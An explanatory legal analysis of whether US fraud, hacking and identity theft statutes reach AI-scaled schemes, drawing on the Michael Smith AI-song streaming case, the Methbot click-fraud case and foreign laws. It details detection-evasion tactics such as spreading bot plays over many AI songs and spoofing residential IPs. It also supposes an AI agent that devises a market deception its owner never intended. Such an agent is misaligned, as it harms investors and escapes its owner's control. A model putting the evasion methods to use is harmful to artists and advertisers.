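# Do Existing Fraud and Computer Misuse Laws Cover AI-Scaled Schemes?

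## What the laws require and how to test a scheme against them

Fraud laws make it a crime to obtain money or property by deception, and computer misuse laws make it a crime to enter or damage a computer without permission. The main US federal law against online fraud is the wire fraud statute, passed in 1952, and the main one against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), first passed in 1984. Prosecutors and legislators now have to consider whether these laws, written long before generative AI, still work against people who use AI and automated software to cheat on a very large scale. Examples include fake music streams, fake ad clicks, phone calls in cloned voices, and floods of trading orders meant to mislead.

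An AI-scaled scheme is an unlawful plan whose volume, reach or concealment depends on AI or automated software. The software can be as simple as a bot (a program that acts on an online service in place of a person) that plays the same songs all day. It can also be a more capable AI agent, a system that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal with little human direction.

AI lets one person run thousands of accounts and convincingly imitate a voice, a face or a song. Neither ability changes the legal question much, because fraud has always depended on whether someone lied to get money, however often or convincingly. Autonomy is harder to fit into fraud law, because fraud requires a human purpose and a program may take a deceptive step that no human chose. Prosecutors charge the offender's own acts, which are fairly ordinary, such as opening accounts, telling the payer that the customers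 are real and collecting the money.

### Wire fraud

A crime consists of elements, which are separate facts that the prosecutor must prove beyond a reasonable doubt. If one is missing, the defendant goes free. The Congressional Research Service's *Mail and Wire Fraud* (2014), a guide that Congress's own research staff wrote for its members, breaks wire fraud into five. Slightly rearranged, they are:

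- Scheme: the defendant devised, or meant to devise, a plan to cheat someone.
- Material falsehood: the plan relied on a lie capable of influencing the decision of the person or body deceived.
- Money or property: the plan aimed to obtain something that the law counts as property.
- Intent to defraud: the defendant's purpose was to get that money or property by deceiving someone.
- Use of wires: the defendant sent an electronic communication across state or national borders, or caused one to go out, in order to carry out the plan.

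The wires element is rarely hard to meet. The statute's links to interstate communication "reach practically all forms of modern communication", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Public Corruption and the Limits of Federal Fraud Statutes*. The U.S. Code's *Fraud by wire, radio, or television* (2011) also covers anyone who "causes to be transmitted" a signal, which naturally describes a person who sets a bot running. Someone "intending to devise" a fraud who sends a message to further it has broken the law even if the scheme fails.

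Wire fraud cases can fail on the property requirement. In *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected the theory that depriving a victim of useful economic information is wire fraud, because such information is not a traditional form of property. A scheme to learn secrets or sway opinion may therefore fall outside the statute, even if it relies on blatant lies.

Two years later, in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a person who uses a material lie to induce a transaction can be guilty of fraud without seeking to cause any economic loss. Stamatios Kousisis and his painting company had won public contracts in Philadelphia by promising to buy supplies through a qualifying disadvantaged business, which in fact only passed invoices along. The company made more than $20 million. The justices unanimously upheld the convictions, even though the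 painting was satisfactory and the agencies lost nothing.

*Kousisis* matters a lot for AI-scaled schemes because the party that pays may lose no money overall. A music service that divides a fixed pool of royalties among artists pays out the same total whether or not bots inflate one artist's count. Such a service was the alleged victim when New York prosecutors charged Michael Smith in 2024 with streaming AI-generated songs to himself. The Congressional Research Service's *Kousisis v. United States and the Reach of Federal Fraud Statutes* (2025) explains that, before the ruling, the federal appeals court that covers New York was among those that required intent to cause economic loss.

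Because fraud does not require proof of loss, materiality matters more, and the Court left its exact meaning open. Under one test, a falsehood is material if a reasonable person in the victim's place would have given it weight. Under a narrower one, it must go "to the very essence of the parties' bargain". An advertiser buys human attention, so a lie about whether humans clicked is material under either test. A lie about which software wrote the advertisement might satisfy only the first, so the choice of test could decide a close case.

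### Conspiracy, hacking and identity theft

Conspiracy has two core elements: two or more people agreed to commit a crime, and the defendant joined the agreement knowing its aim and intending it to succeed. Federal law has separate conspiracy provisions for wire fraud, computer misuse and identity theft. Conspiring to commit wire fraud carries the same maximum sentence as the fraud itself, according to the Congressional Research Service's abbreviated edition of *Mail and Wire Fraud*. A person who commits fraud alone using a thousand bots has not committed conspiracy, because the agreement must involve at least two people.

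The CFAA grew out of concern about computer break-ins. In explaining why the country needed such a law, a House committee in 1984 cited *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager accidentally gets into the military's nuclear command computer. *Cybercrime and the Law* (Berris, 2023) lists seven offenses in the current version. Two protect national security information and government computers. Three of the other five matter most here, and the U.S. Code sets out their elements.

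- Obtaining information, section 1030(a)(2): the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, or went beyond the access allowed, and got information from it.
- Computer fraud, section 1030(a)(4): the defendant did so knowingly and with intent to defraud, and the access furthered the fraud and yielded something of value.
- Damage, section 1030(a)(5)(A): the defendant knowingly sent a program or command and so intentionally harmed a computer or its data without authorization.

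The remaining two cover trafficking in passwords and making extortionate threats. For most purposes the computer must be a "protected computer", which includes any machine "used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce". In practice, that covers almost everything connected to the internet. Permission is the difficult element because Congress defined "exceeds authorized access" but never defined "without authorization", and the limits of both phrases need separate discussion. Where permission is in doubt and the scheme involves a lie about money, prosecutors can charge wire fraud instead, which Berris describes as the alternative for electronic fraud without unauthorized access.

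Identity theft under section 1028(a)(7) has four main elements: (1) the defendant knowingly transferred, possessed or used a means of identification; (2) it belonged to another person; (3) the defendant had no lawful authority to use it; and (4) the defendant acted with intent to commit, or in connection with, a federal crime or state felony. The conduct must also have some link to interstate commerce or the mail, which is usually easy to show online. "Means of identification" covers names, social security numbers and unique biometric data such as a "voice print". Congress added that term in Public Law 105-318 (1998), long before people could clone voices on ordinary computers. Whether a synthetic imitation of a voice counts as a voice print is less clear than the wording suggests.

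Section 1028A, on aggravated identity theft, applies when someone uses another person's identification "during and in relation to" certain other felonies. The list includes wire fraud and felony violations of the CFAA. The maximum prison terms for all these offenses differ enormously:

| Offense | Usual maximum for a first offense |
|---|---|
| Wire fraud | 20 years; 30 if it affects a financial institution |
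| CFAA, obtaining information | 1 year; 5 if done for financial gain |
| CFAA, computer fraud | 5 years |
| CFAA, intentional damage | 1 year; 10 if it causes a listed harm, such as losses of $5,000 in a year |
| Identity theft | 5 years; 15 if the offender gains $1,000 or more in a year |
| Aggravated identity theft | a fixed 2 years, on top of the sentence for the other felony |

A prosecutor who can prove a lie told for money would start with wire fraud. TRAC, which compiles federal enforcement records, counted 1,472 wire fraud prosecutions in its fiscal 2026 data through March, compared with 166 under section 1028.

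### The order of questions, and four ways to fail

Taking a new scheme, a prosecutor can work through the elements in roughly this order:

1. Did someone lie to obtain money or property, and did the lie matter to the person who paid?
2. Did someone enter or damage a computer without permission?
3. Did a human being intend the deception or the intrusion?
4. Who was that person, and what evidence connects them to the software?
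5. Does the statute apply where the conduct took place, and can a court get hold of the defendant?
6. What sentence follows, and does it reflect the size of the scheme?

In practice, investigators move back and forth between these questions, and a yes to either of the first two is enough to continue. The order is useful mainly because an unfavorable answer means something different at each step.

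A coverage gap is harmful conduct that fits no existing offense. A plausible example is a fake video of a candidate that aims to change votes without asking anyone for money. It is a poor fit for wire fraud, which requires a scheme to obtain money or property. In July 2026 Senator Adam Schiff and Representative Ro Khanna reintroduced the AI Ads Act, which would ban fraudulent AI-generated misrepresentation of candidates. The gap is only partial, however. According to *Bill Targets Fraudulent AI Political Ads* (2026), the bill would extend existing prohibitions and remove the need to show that a misrepresentation was "damaging", and 30 states have similar laws. Only a legislature can close a real coverage gap, because a court cannot convict someone of conduct that no statute forbids.

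A proof gap arises when the conduct fits an offense but the prosecutor cannot prove an element or identify the person responsible. The remedy is evidence and people who know how to gather it. On September 15, 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill aimed at this gap, the GUARD Act. Reddick (2026) reports in *House passes bill to equip local law enforcement with scam-fighting tools* that the bill answers a common complaint from victims of online scams, that their cases are too small for federal investigators and too technical for local police. It would let police spend existing federal grants on fraud analysts, investigative software and training in how to trace stolen cryptocurrency. A new crime would do little for these victims, and one that applied only to fraud committed with AI would add to the prosecutor's burden by requiring proof that AI was used.

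A problem with intent can be either a proof gap or a coverage gap. If a trader told a program to deceive the market and then deleted the instructions, there is a proof gap, because the intent existed but the evidence is gone. If an AI agent came up with the deception by itself, and its owner neither wanted nor suspected it, there is a coverage gap, because the owner had no intent for investigators to find. Willful blindness falls between these cases. It means deliberately avoiding confirmation of a fact one believes is probably true, and courts treat it as knowledge.

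A reach gap exists when prosecutors can prove the offense but the offender lies outside the statute's territory or the court's power. These are separate obstacles. Congress wrote the CFAA to include some computers "located outside the United States", so the statute can apply to an attack abroad even if U.S. courts cannot reach the attacker. Global Relay's *Assistant AG Argentieri speaks about combatting the criminal misuse of AI* covers a speech in which Nicole Argentieri, then a senior Justice Department official, said that criminals, their infrastructure, the evidence and the victims are often in other countries. Extradition, shared evidence and the seizure of money or servers within reach can help.

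Finally, a penalty gap exists when a conviction leads to a sentence that does not reflect the scheme's scale. Legislators can raise the maximum sentence, or judges and prosecutors can use the discretion they already have.

Mistaking an enforcement problem for a gap in the law leads to new laws that don't solve the problem. For example, a caller in an overseas compound might use a clone of a daughter's voice to steal her retired father's savings. Wire fraud law already covers that call. A new voice-cloning offense would let prosecutors file a second charge, but they still could not arrest the caller.

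### Executive Order 14409 and the dispute over new laws

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order deals mostly with cyber defense and government access to advanced AI models, but Section 4 directs the Attorney General to "prioritize the enforcement" of the federal identity theft statute (18 U.S.C. 1028), the CFAA (18 U.S.C. 1030), the wire fraud statute (18 U.S.C. 1343) and all other applicable federal criminal laws.

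The section is narrower than that list suggests. It covers people who use AI to break into or damage a computer without permission, and people who use AI "while engaged in such illegal access to further any other crime". The word "such" limits the second part to crimes connected to a break-in. The examples in the next sentence also involve illegal access. They include breaches of information systems and "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data or information" for later criminal use. So the caller with the cloned voice, who talks a victim into a bank transfer and never touches the victim's computer, commits wire fraud but falls outside the president's stated priority. Bots that stream songs through accounts the service allowed someone to open are probably outside it too. Prosecutors can still bring both kinds of cases.

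Section 4 of the executive order does not create an offense, which only Congress could do. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), writes that the section adds no new criminal liability but may signal more prosecutions. The order's other tasks had deadlines of 30 or 60 days, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the prosecution task as "Ongoing and without stated due date".

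The Trump administration is not the first to rely on existing offenses. In February 2024 Lisa Monaco, then the Justice Department's second in command, announced that prosecutors would seek harsher sentences under existing laws for certain crimes committed with AI. "Like a firearm, AI can also enhance the danger of a crime," she said, as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Announces Stiffer Penalties for Crimes Committed with the Use of AI* (2024). The Trump administration has gone further by opposing state AI regulations, and in January 2026 the department set up a task force to challenge them, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*.

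Legislators and advocacy groups on the other side want laws that name AI. Representatives Ted Lieu and Neal Dunn have proposed the AI Fraud Deterrence Act, which would add AI-specific penalties to the federal fraud statutes. Dunn argued, in remarks that NBC News reported, that AI is moving fast and "our laws must keep up". Common Cause, a watchdog group, supports the AI Ads Act. PYMNTS's *Senate Judiciary Committee Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026) reports that the committee advanced that bill, which targets unauthorized AI replicas of people, in June 2026. The AI Ads Act and the NO FAKES Act try to close coverage gaps, whereas Lieu and Dunn are mostly concerned with penalties, so someone could sensibly back one proposal and oppose another.

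A more general objection to existing law is that it applies too late. Babwah Brennen, Frazier and Vinals Musquera (2025), in *Are Existing Consumer Protections Enough for AI?*, examined the claim that current rules already cover most AI harms to consumers. In lending, they found that general bans on deceptive practices plausibly apply to AI but "don't require upfront risk mitigation", such as audits or disclosures. That is a fair criticism of consumer law, but it has less force against fraud statutes, under which a prosecutor can charge a scheme, an attempt or a conspiracy before any victim pays. Still, somebody has to notice the scheme first, and duties on platforms or AI developers might help with that in a way a criminal statute does not.

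Some judges worry instead that the wire fraud statute already covers too much. Concurring in *Kousisis*, Justice Gorsuch imagined a babysitter who lies about her criminal record, gets the job and takes excellent care of the children. He thought the majority's reasoning could expose her to federal fraud charges. The Congressional Research Service lists ways Congress could narrow the statute, including an express requirement of economic harm. That requirement would also give a defense to anyone whose bots cheated a service out of money it would have paid to someone else anyway.

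## Finding the deception: bots streaming AI-generated songs

Michael Smith, a musician from Cornelius, North Carolina, used bots of that kind. From 2017 to 2024 he ran thousands of accounts on Spotify, Apple Music, Amazon Music and YouTube Music, had them continuously play songs he owned, and collected the royalties. Federal prosecutors in New York charged him in September 2024 with wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud and conspiracy to launder money. He pleaded guilty to the wire fraud conspiracy on March 19, 2026, and on October 6 Judge John Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026).

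The fullest account of the scheme is the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), which quotes extensively from Smith's emails. He lied so often that his guilt was never in much doubt. The harder question for later cases is which of his lies were necessary to make the scheme illegal.

### How a fake stream earns real money

A streaming platform does not pay a set price per play. It sets aside a percentage of its revenue and divides that pool in proportion to streams. One pool goes to performers and record companies, usually through distributors, the firms that place music on the platforms. Another goes to songwriters and publishers through bodies such as the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC), a nonprofit that collects royalties for the digital reproduction of songs. In both cases the sum is roughly:

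payment = pool × (your streams ÷ everyone's streams)

Suppose a month's royalty pool is $1 million and real listeners play 200 million songs. Each play is worth half a cent, so a songwriter with 2 million plays gets $10,000. Then someone uses bots to play their own songs 10 million times. The platform still pays out $1 million, but about $47,600 of it goes to the bot owner, and the songwriter's share drops to about $9,520 even though just as many people listened to the songwriter's work.

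Hypebot's *Apple Music has flagged 2B fraudulent streams. Here's what I actually see* treats this kind of fraud as a predictable result of the payment model, which prosecutions don't change. That seems right, because if a platform divided each subscriber's fee only among the artists that subscriber played, most bot accounts would earn less than they cost.

Smith worked out his own income on October 20, 2017, in an email to himself:

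- 52 cloud computing accounts × 20 bot accounts on each = 1,040 bot accounts
- 1,040 bot accounts × 636 streams a day = 661,440 streams a day
- 661,440 streams × $0.005 = $3,307.20 a day, or $1,207,128 a year

At 636 streams a day, an account started a new song about every two minutes and 16 seconds, day and night. It earned $3.18 a day, or about $95 a month, when an ordinary subscription cost around $10 a month. Smith cut that cost by buying family plans, which are cheaper per user.

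The operation later grew to as many as 10,000 active accounts. In a single month of 2023, the bots produced 80.9 million streams, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026). Taylor Swift's whole catalog drew 9.3 million on the same kind of plan that month, according to Novaknown's *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026). In February 2024, Smith boasted of more than 4 billion streams and $12 million since 2019, which is about 0.3 cents per stream, less than the half cent he had estimated.

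### What AI did, and what it didn't

Smith needed many songs to avoid detection, because platforms look for tracks with implausible numbers of plays. "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down," he wrote in May 2019. He owned only a small catalog. He tried using a music publicist's songs and then selling fake streams to other musicians, but neither gave him enough songs.

In 2018 Smith began working with the chief executive of an AI music company and a music promoter. Prosecutors have not announced charges against either. Under a 2019 contract the company agreed to supply between 1,000 and 10,000 songs a month, and Smith eventually received hundreds of thousands. Spreading 661,440 daily streams over 100,000 songs instead of 100 reduces the daily plays per song from more than 6,600 to fewer than seven. The supplier wrote that the product was "not 'music,' it's 'instant music'".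 Smith gave the files randomly generated titles such as "Zygotic Washstands" and artist names such as "Calm Baseball".

Apart from generating the songs, AI did nothing important. The bots were macros, small scripts that pressed play in browser tabs on rented cloud computers. Opening thousands of accounts was tedious manual work, and people, some of them abroad, typed in the sign-up details. In its press release, the Justice Department called the case "Super-Intelligence Assisted" fraud, which overstates the technology involved, a song generator from 2018 and some scripts.

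Prosecutors charged Smith with lying to inflate streaming data, not with generating the songs. If real people had chosen to play them, the platforms would not have been deceived about the audience. AI helped Smith avoid being caught for longer, and the emails about needing "a TON of content with small amounts of Streams" gave prosecutors strong evidence of intent.

### The falsehoods in the indictment

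Prosecutors described several kinds of lie, told to different companies:

| What was false | Who received it | Example from the indictment |
|---|---|---|
| The account holders | Platforms | Made-up names and addresses, grouped into "families" |
| Promises not to fake streams | Platforms and distributors | An assurance to a Florida distributor in March 2023 |
| The listening | Platforms, and through them the royalty bodies | Bot plays that looked like the choices of real users |
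| The cardholders | A company that issued debit cards | Dozens of invented employees |
| Written denials | Distributors, a platform and the MLC | "I have never done anything to artificially inflate my streams" |

Smith began denying fraud in March 2018, when a Manhattan distributor warned him that one song showed signs of streaming abuse. He replied that he had "no intentions of committing streaming fraud". That October, the same distributor told him it planned to remove his releases, and he called the accusation "absolutely wrong and crazy". In 2019, he denied everything to a second distributor and to a platform. When the MLC stopped paying him in the spring of 2023 and confronted him, his representatives insisted that he had written all the songs himself.

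That last claim is a separate lie, about authorship. US copyright law protects only works with a human author, so who wrote the songs could affect whether the MLC owed Smith anything, even for genuine plays. Authorship would have mattered much less to a platform that accepted AI music. Prosecutors didn't need this lie, because Smith had also lied about the listeners.

The card company got its money, because Smith funded the cards with $1.3 million of earlier royalties. Its only loss was not knowing who was really using the cards, and since *Ciminelli*, withholding useful information from someone has not been enough for wire fraud. The lies about employees are best understood as a step in the royalty scheme, because they helped make thousands of accounts look as if different people were paying for them.

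### If nobody had asked him

If the distributors and the MLC had never written to Smith, he would have made no denials, and almost everything false in the scheme would have gone to software. A web form accepted the invented names, a click recorded his agreement to the terms, and servers counted the plays. This raises the question of whether a person can defraud a machine.

The wire fraud statute has no provision on whether a computer program can be deceived. Liability depends mostly on the defendant's plan, and in *Neder v. United States* (1999) the Supreme Court held that prosecutors need not prove that the victim justifiably relied on the lie, as someone suing for fraud traditionally must. They still have to show that the falsehood was material, meaning that it could influence the decision of whoever received it. A defense lawyer could argue that a royalty program has no beliefs and makes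 no decisions, so no falsehood can be material to it.

I think most prosecutors would say that whoever feeds the payment software false plays is deceiving the company that runs it. On this view, staff at the platforms and the MLC had already chosen to pay for real listening and built the software to carry out that choice. In *Kousisis* the justices used a test of materiality that looks to "the effect on the likely or actual behavior of the recipient", as quoted in Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Broadens Wire Fraud Liability to Include Fraudulent Inducement* (2025). The evidence of that effect is strong here, since the MLC stopped paying when it suspected fraud and federal regulations make manipulated streams ineligible for its royalties.

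So the case would probably have survived without a single denial. No court has ruled on it, however, because Smith pleaded guilty.

The denials did help prosecutors in another way. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the source of that materiality test, the Supreme Court reasoned that a payer who knows about a violation and pays anyway probably doesn't consider it important. Smith received his first warning in 2018 and, as Novaknown points out, the platforms were still paying him years later. His lawyers could have argued that the industry knew about his bots and didn't much care, but the emails let prosecutors reply that the companies only suspected him of using bots and that he kept persuading them otherwise.

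### Is breaking the terms of service enough?

Spotify and its rivals generally forbid bots in their terms of service, which all users accept but few read. Prosecutors listed Smith's acceptance of such terms among his lies. But if breaking a term were fraud in itself, many subscribers would be guilty of it.

A broken promise is normally a matter for a civil lawsuit. It becomes fraud when the person never meant to keep the promise and made it to get money or property. The federal appeals court that covers New York applied this rule in a 2016 case against the mortgage lender Countrywide, throwing out a penalty of more than $1.2 billion. The government had shown that Countrywide knowingly sold loans that fell short of its contracts, but not that anyone intended to break those contracts when agreeing to them.

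Smith fails that test easily, since he opened the accounts to run bots on them. A subscriber who signs up honestly and a year later sets a script to loop a friend's album has broken the same term, but told no lie at signup, so prosecutors would have to rely on the fake plays themselves.

The terms also help determine whether a play is a false statement. One of Smith's distributors defined manipulation as plays that "do not represent bona fide end-user listening". Once the parties have agreed that a stream means a person listening, a bot's stream conveys something untrue. By contrast, it is hard to find a lie in *Sleepify*, a silent album that the American band Vulfpeck released in 2014 and asked fans to play on Spotify overnight while they slept. Spotify took the album down, but real people held those accounts and chose to press play, and the band had publicly announced what it was doing.

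Materiality also screens out trivial breaches. Farella Braun + Martel's *In Unanimous 'Kousisis' Decision, US Supreme Court Widens Scope* (2025) highlights the Court's phrase "demanding materiality requirement". A false audience affects what people pay, which a false birthday on a music account would rarely do.

According to Criminal Legal News, the Supreme Court's *Ciminelli* opinion criticized a theory of fraud that "criminalizes traditionally civil matters". A prosecutor who could prove only that someone broke a contract's ban on bots would be close to doing the same, and would be wise to look for the invented names first.

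### Laws that cover deceived machines

Some countries have settled by statute whether lying to a machine can be fraud. Under the UK's Fraud Act 2006, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation, intending to gain money or property or to cause a loss. Section 2(5) adds that someone can make a representation by submitting it to a system or device, "with or without human intervention". Parliament added this because the older English deception offenses depended on misleading a human mind, which didn't suit card terminals and online forms. The offense doesn't require anyone to believe the lie or lose anything. A British prosecutor in a case like Smith's would still have to persuade a jury that a play implies a listener, but wouldn't have to argue about whether software makes decisions.

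Denmark's data fraud offense, section 279a of the criminal code, doesn't require prosecutors to identify a false statement. It covers people who unlawfully influence the result of data processing for gain. The charge in Retten i Næstved's *AM2025.02.18Ø* (2024), an unrelated Danish district court case, closely follows that wording.

They used the offense against a musician from East Jutland who faked streams of 689 tracks between 2013 and 2016. For a time he was the 46th highest-earning musician in Denmark without any radio play, according to the Danish Rights Alliance's *Dane Sentenced to 1,5 years in prison in Historic Streaming Fraud Case* (2024). Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud leads to prison sentence for Danish man* reports that prosecutors told the court 244 tracks had 5.5 million plays in one week. That is about 22,500 plays per track, the sort of pattern Smith bought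 AI songs to avoid.

The Danish scheme apparently involved no AI, and the defendant had the same shortage of songs. He edited other musicians' recordings and released 37 tracks under his own name, so the court convicted him of copyright infringement as well as data fraud. Smith's contract gave him ownership of everything the AI company supplied, and he faced no copyright charge. AI seems to have slightly reduced the number of offenses prosecutors could charge in Smith's case, because he didn't need to copy other people's songs.

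In March 2024 the trial court sentenced him to 18 months in prison, of which he had to serve three. In February 2025 the Western High Court raised the sentence to two years, again with three months to serve, after finding that he had taken at least 3.5 million kroner (roughly $500,000). It confiscated that sum from him and his company but left the rights holders' compensation claims to a separate civil case. Their representatives complained about this in the Danish Rights Alliance's *High Court Increases Sentence in Streaming Fraud Case* (2025). They had reported him in 2018 and had still not been compensated.

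Germany's law is close to Denmark's but requires more. Ordinary fraud under section 263 of the German criminal code requires a person to hold a mistaken belief, so in 1986 legislators added section 263a, on computer fraud. It applies to someone who, for unlawful gain, influences the result of data processing, for example by using incorrect data, and thereby damages another person's assets. A German prosecutor would therefore have to show who lost money because of the bots, which an American prosecutor can now mostly avoid.

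Melissa Morgia of IFPI, which represents record companies worldwide, told WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, that "the legal tools to take action globally are there" and that the problem is putting them to use. IFPI wants more prosecutions, so it has a reason to say this, but the Danish and American convictions support her claim.

### Who lost the money?

The platforms owed the royalty pool anyway, and they may even have profited from the scheme, because Smith paid for thousands of subscriptions and a platform keeps part of every fee. The loss fell on other songwriters and performers, whom he never contacted.

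That arrangement gives a defense lawyer two arguments. One is based on *Ciminelli*, in which prosecutors accused Louis Ciminelli, who ran a construction company in Buffalo, New York, of rigging the bidding for a state-funded development. They relied on the lost-information theory, which the Supreme Court later rejected. *Supreme Court Repudiates "Right-to-Control" Theory Under the Federal Wire Fraud Statute* (Dankworth, Gleeson and colleagues, 2023) quotes the opinion as saying that under this theory "almost any deceptive act could be a crime". Smith's lawyers could have argued that the platforms, too, lost only information, in their case about who was listening.

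The trouble with this argument is that Smith used the false information to get money, and he got it. *Ciminelli* would have been a real obstacle if he had faked streams just to look popular and collected nothing.

The other argument is that the payer suffered no loss. Under *Kousisis*, as the Congressional Research Service explains, the injury is spending money in reliance on lies. The platforms and the MLC held the royalties, were lied to about the listening, and paid Smith, so his case avoids a dispute among courts over whether the person deceived must also be the one who loses property. Prosecutors had also alleged from the start that the money should have gone to other artists, so they had a loss to show if a court required one.

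Smith is easier to prosecute than Stamatios Kousisis, whose company at least painted the structures it was paid to paint. The no-loss argument still had some chance of succeeding in the New York federal courts when Smith pleaded not guilty in September 2024, but almost none by the time he changed his plea, ten months after *Kousisis*.

### The plea and the sentence

Each of the three original charges carried up to 20 years in prison. Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m* reports that the plea carried a maximum of five, although it too was for wire fraud conspiracy. The indictment used section 1349, which has the same maximum sentence as the planned crime. The plea was probably under section 371, the general conspiracy statute, which covers agreements to commit any federal offense and has a five-year maximum. This is a common bargain in which the defendant gives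 up a trial in exchange for a lower maximum sentence.

The amount of money shrank too. The indictment alleged that the scheme brought in more than $10 million, while Smith agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64, a figure that Sonic Perspectives' *North Carolina Man Stole $8M From Real Artists* also gives. A forfeiture figure in a plea is negotiated and often reflects what the defendant personally kept. In 2019 Smith wrote that the AI executive and the promoter were each receiving 10% of the proceeds. Subtracting their 20% from a little over $10 million leaves about $8.1 million, which nearly matches the forfeiture, but it is a guess that their shares explain the gap. Money that the MLC withheld, or streams that prosecutors could not prove were fake, might explain it instead.

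According to CMU, a music business news service, Smith told the judge at the plea hearing, "I knew that it was illegal to lie to get money," which is close to a definition of intent to defraud.

His lawyers asked for no prison time. They called the losses "a drop in an ocean" and argued that no individual artist had suffered meaningful harm, Novaknown reports. They also argued that artificial streaming was common in the industry, including at major labels, and that publicity about the case would deter others without a prison sentence.

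The arithmetic behind the first point is correct. Platforms pay out billions of dollars a year, so Smith's share cost a typical songwriter very little. Judge Koeltl replied, "The victims are the artists," and small losses to a great many people do add up to $8 million. Smith spread the fake plays over his own songs to escape detection, while the losses were spread over everyone else's songs automatically because royalties come from a shared pool. Novaknown confuses the two when it argues that Smith spread the theft thin so that no single victim would notice.

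The defense's claim that others also fake streams could help either side. *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (Cooke, 2026) reports that the Music Fights Fraud Alliance, an industry group, told the court that people fake streams because of a "perceived lack of a legal risk". If the practice is as widespread as the defense said, that supports a sentence that would deter others. It also gives the one American who was going to prison for it a fair reason to complain that others were not.

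Prosecutor Nicholas Chiuchiolo stressed that the fraud lasted a long time and that Smith lied when companies questioned him. The plea agreement gave a sentencing range of 46 to 57 months, according to Complex, and prosecutors sought about four years. Koeltl called the crime "extremely serious" and sentenced Smith to 18 months. Smith apologized in tears and told the court he hoped to work in audio production after prison to pay back the $8 million.

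## Choosing between fraud and hacking charges: click fraud

Three years before prosecutors charged Smith, a Brooklyn jury convicted Aleksandr Zhukov, a Russian citizen, of faking audiences for advertisements. Zhukov's victims paid more than $7 million, somewhat less than Smith's scheme brought in, and he got ten years in prison. Both men rented the computers that ran their bots. Other ad fraudsters have infected strangers' computers and used those, which lets prosecutors add hacking charges. Those charges can bring a conviction when the fraud charges fail. In 2017 another Brooklyn jury acquitted Fabio Gasperini, an Italian, of fraud and convicted him only of breaking into computers.

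### What advertisers pay for

When someone opens a web page, software often auctions the advertising space before the page appears. The indictment on which Zhukov stood trial, *United States v. Zhukov* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York, 2020), describes the companies involved. A supply-side platform runs the auction for the publisher, and demand-side platforms bid for advertisers. Advertisers commonly pay a lump sum, while publishers earn money based on the number of views or clicks their ads receive. Ad networks connect publishers with the platforms for a fee.

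An advertiser can't see its audience. Ad platforms rely on data from the visitor's computer, such as the address of the page, the type of browser and the IP address (the number that identifies a device's internet connection). The platform is selling a chance to reach a person, so the data misleads the advertiser if a program opened the page. When the program plays the ad, the platform records a view even though no person saw it.

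Click fraudsters usually lie to people as well, because they have to sign contracts with ad networks to get paid. That makes it harder for them to argue that they deceived only a machine.

On one day in October 2016, Zhukov's group recorded 442 million requests for bids, more than 16 million fake views and $56,000 in revenue. Each view earned about a third of a cent, roughly what Smith got for a stream. Smith's fake streams cost the platforms nothing overall, but advertisers paid for Zhukov's fake views and got nothing in return. Prosecutors could therefore show an ordinary financial loss, though *Kousisis* later made that unnecessary.

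### Methbot and its rented servers

The advertising industry calls Zhukov's operation Methbot. From September 2014 he ran Media Methane, a company that other ad networks paid to place ads on publishers' websites. Instead, he used more than 2,000 rented servers in Dallas and Amsterdam to load the ads on nearly blank pages. He falsely gave each page the address of a real site, such as The New York Times.

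His programmers tried to make the servers look like people. According to an earlier indictment in the Eastern District of New York, *United States v. Zhukov* (2018), they simulated mouse movements, set the servers to New York time and planned for videos to play for 60 to 90 seconds, because advertisers often refused to pay for shorter views. Zhukov wanted about 40% of the fake visitors to appear signed in to Facebook. He also leased hundreds of thousands of IP addresses and registered many of them in the names of internet providers such as Comcast, so that datacenter traffic seemed to come from American homes.

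Prosecutors charged Zhukov with wire fraud, money laundering and conspiracy to commit each. They didn't charge him with computer intrusion, presumably because he had rented the servers from datacenters and was free to run his own programs on them. They also didn't charge him with identity theft. He had used the names of Comcast and other companies, but the identity theft statute covers information that identifies a specific individual, not a company.

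The evidence of deception was strong. The code contained names such as "FakeClient" and "FakedPixel", and Zhukov had called himself the "king of fraud" to a co-conspirator. After White Ops, a New York cybersecurity company, exposed the operation in December 2016, one of Zhukov's programmers deleted more than 96,000 emails. Another privately admitted writing code for the scheme and said that "the companies that get fooled consider it fraud".

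At trial, staff from White Ops and Google explained how the traffic differed from that of human visitors. An FBI computer scientist testified that almost all the IP addresses she found on Zhukov's drive matched White Ops' list. The jury convicted him on all four counts in May 2021.

### Zhukov's defense and his appeal

The Record's *Self-described “king of fraud” is convicted for role in Methbot scam* (2021) reports Zhukov's claim that his advertising business was "absolutely legal", had no victims and ran on artificial intelligence tools that he had developed. Little in either indictment resembles AI. Prosecutors described an automated browser that clicked a random number of times and could start and stop a video. Even if Zhukov did use AI, that would not have helped him much, because an advertiser who believes that a person saw the ad has been misled, whatever kind of software faked the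 visit.

A better argument was that some customers wanted bots. A website owner might buy fake visitors to improve the site's rating, and a buyer who knows the visitors are fake isn't deceived. Zhukov raised this when he asked the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, to reduce the amount he had to forfeit. In *United States v. Zhukov* (2023), the judges accepted the trial court's view that there was "zero or close to zero evidence" for it. Buyers who know the traffic is fake may also be taking part in the fraud. Sergey Ovsyannikov, from Kazakhstan, bought Methbot traffic for his own companies and advised Zhukov's team on making it pass as real, and prosecutors charged him as a conspirator.

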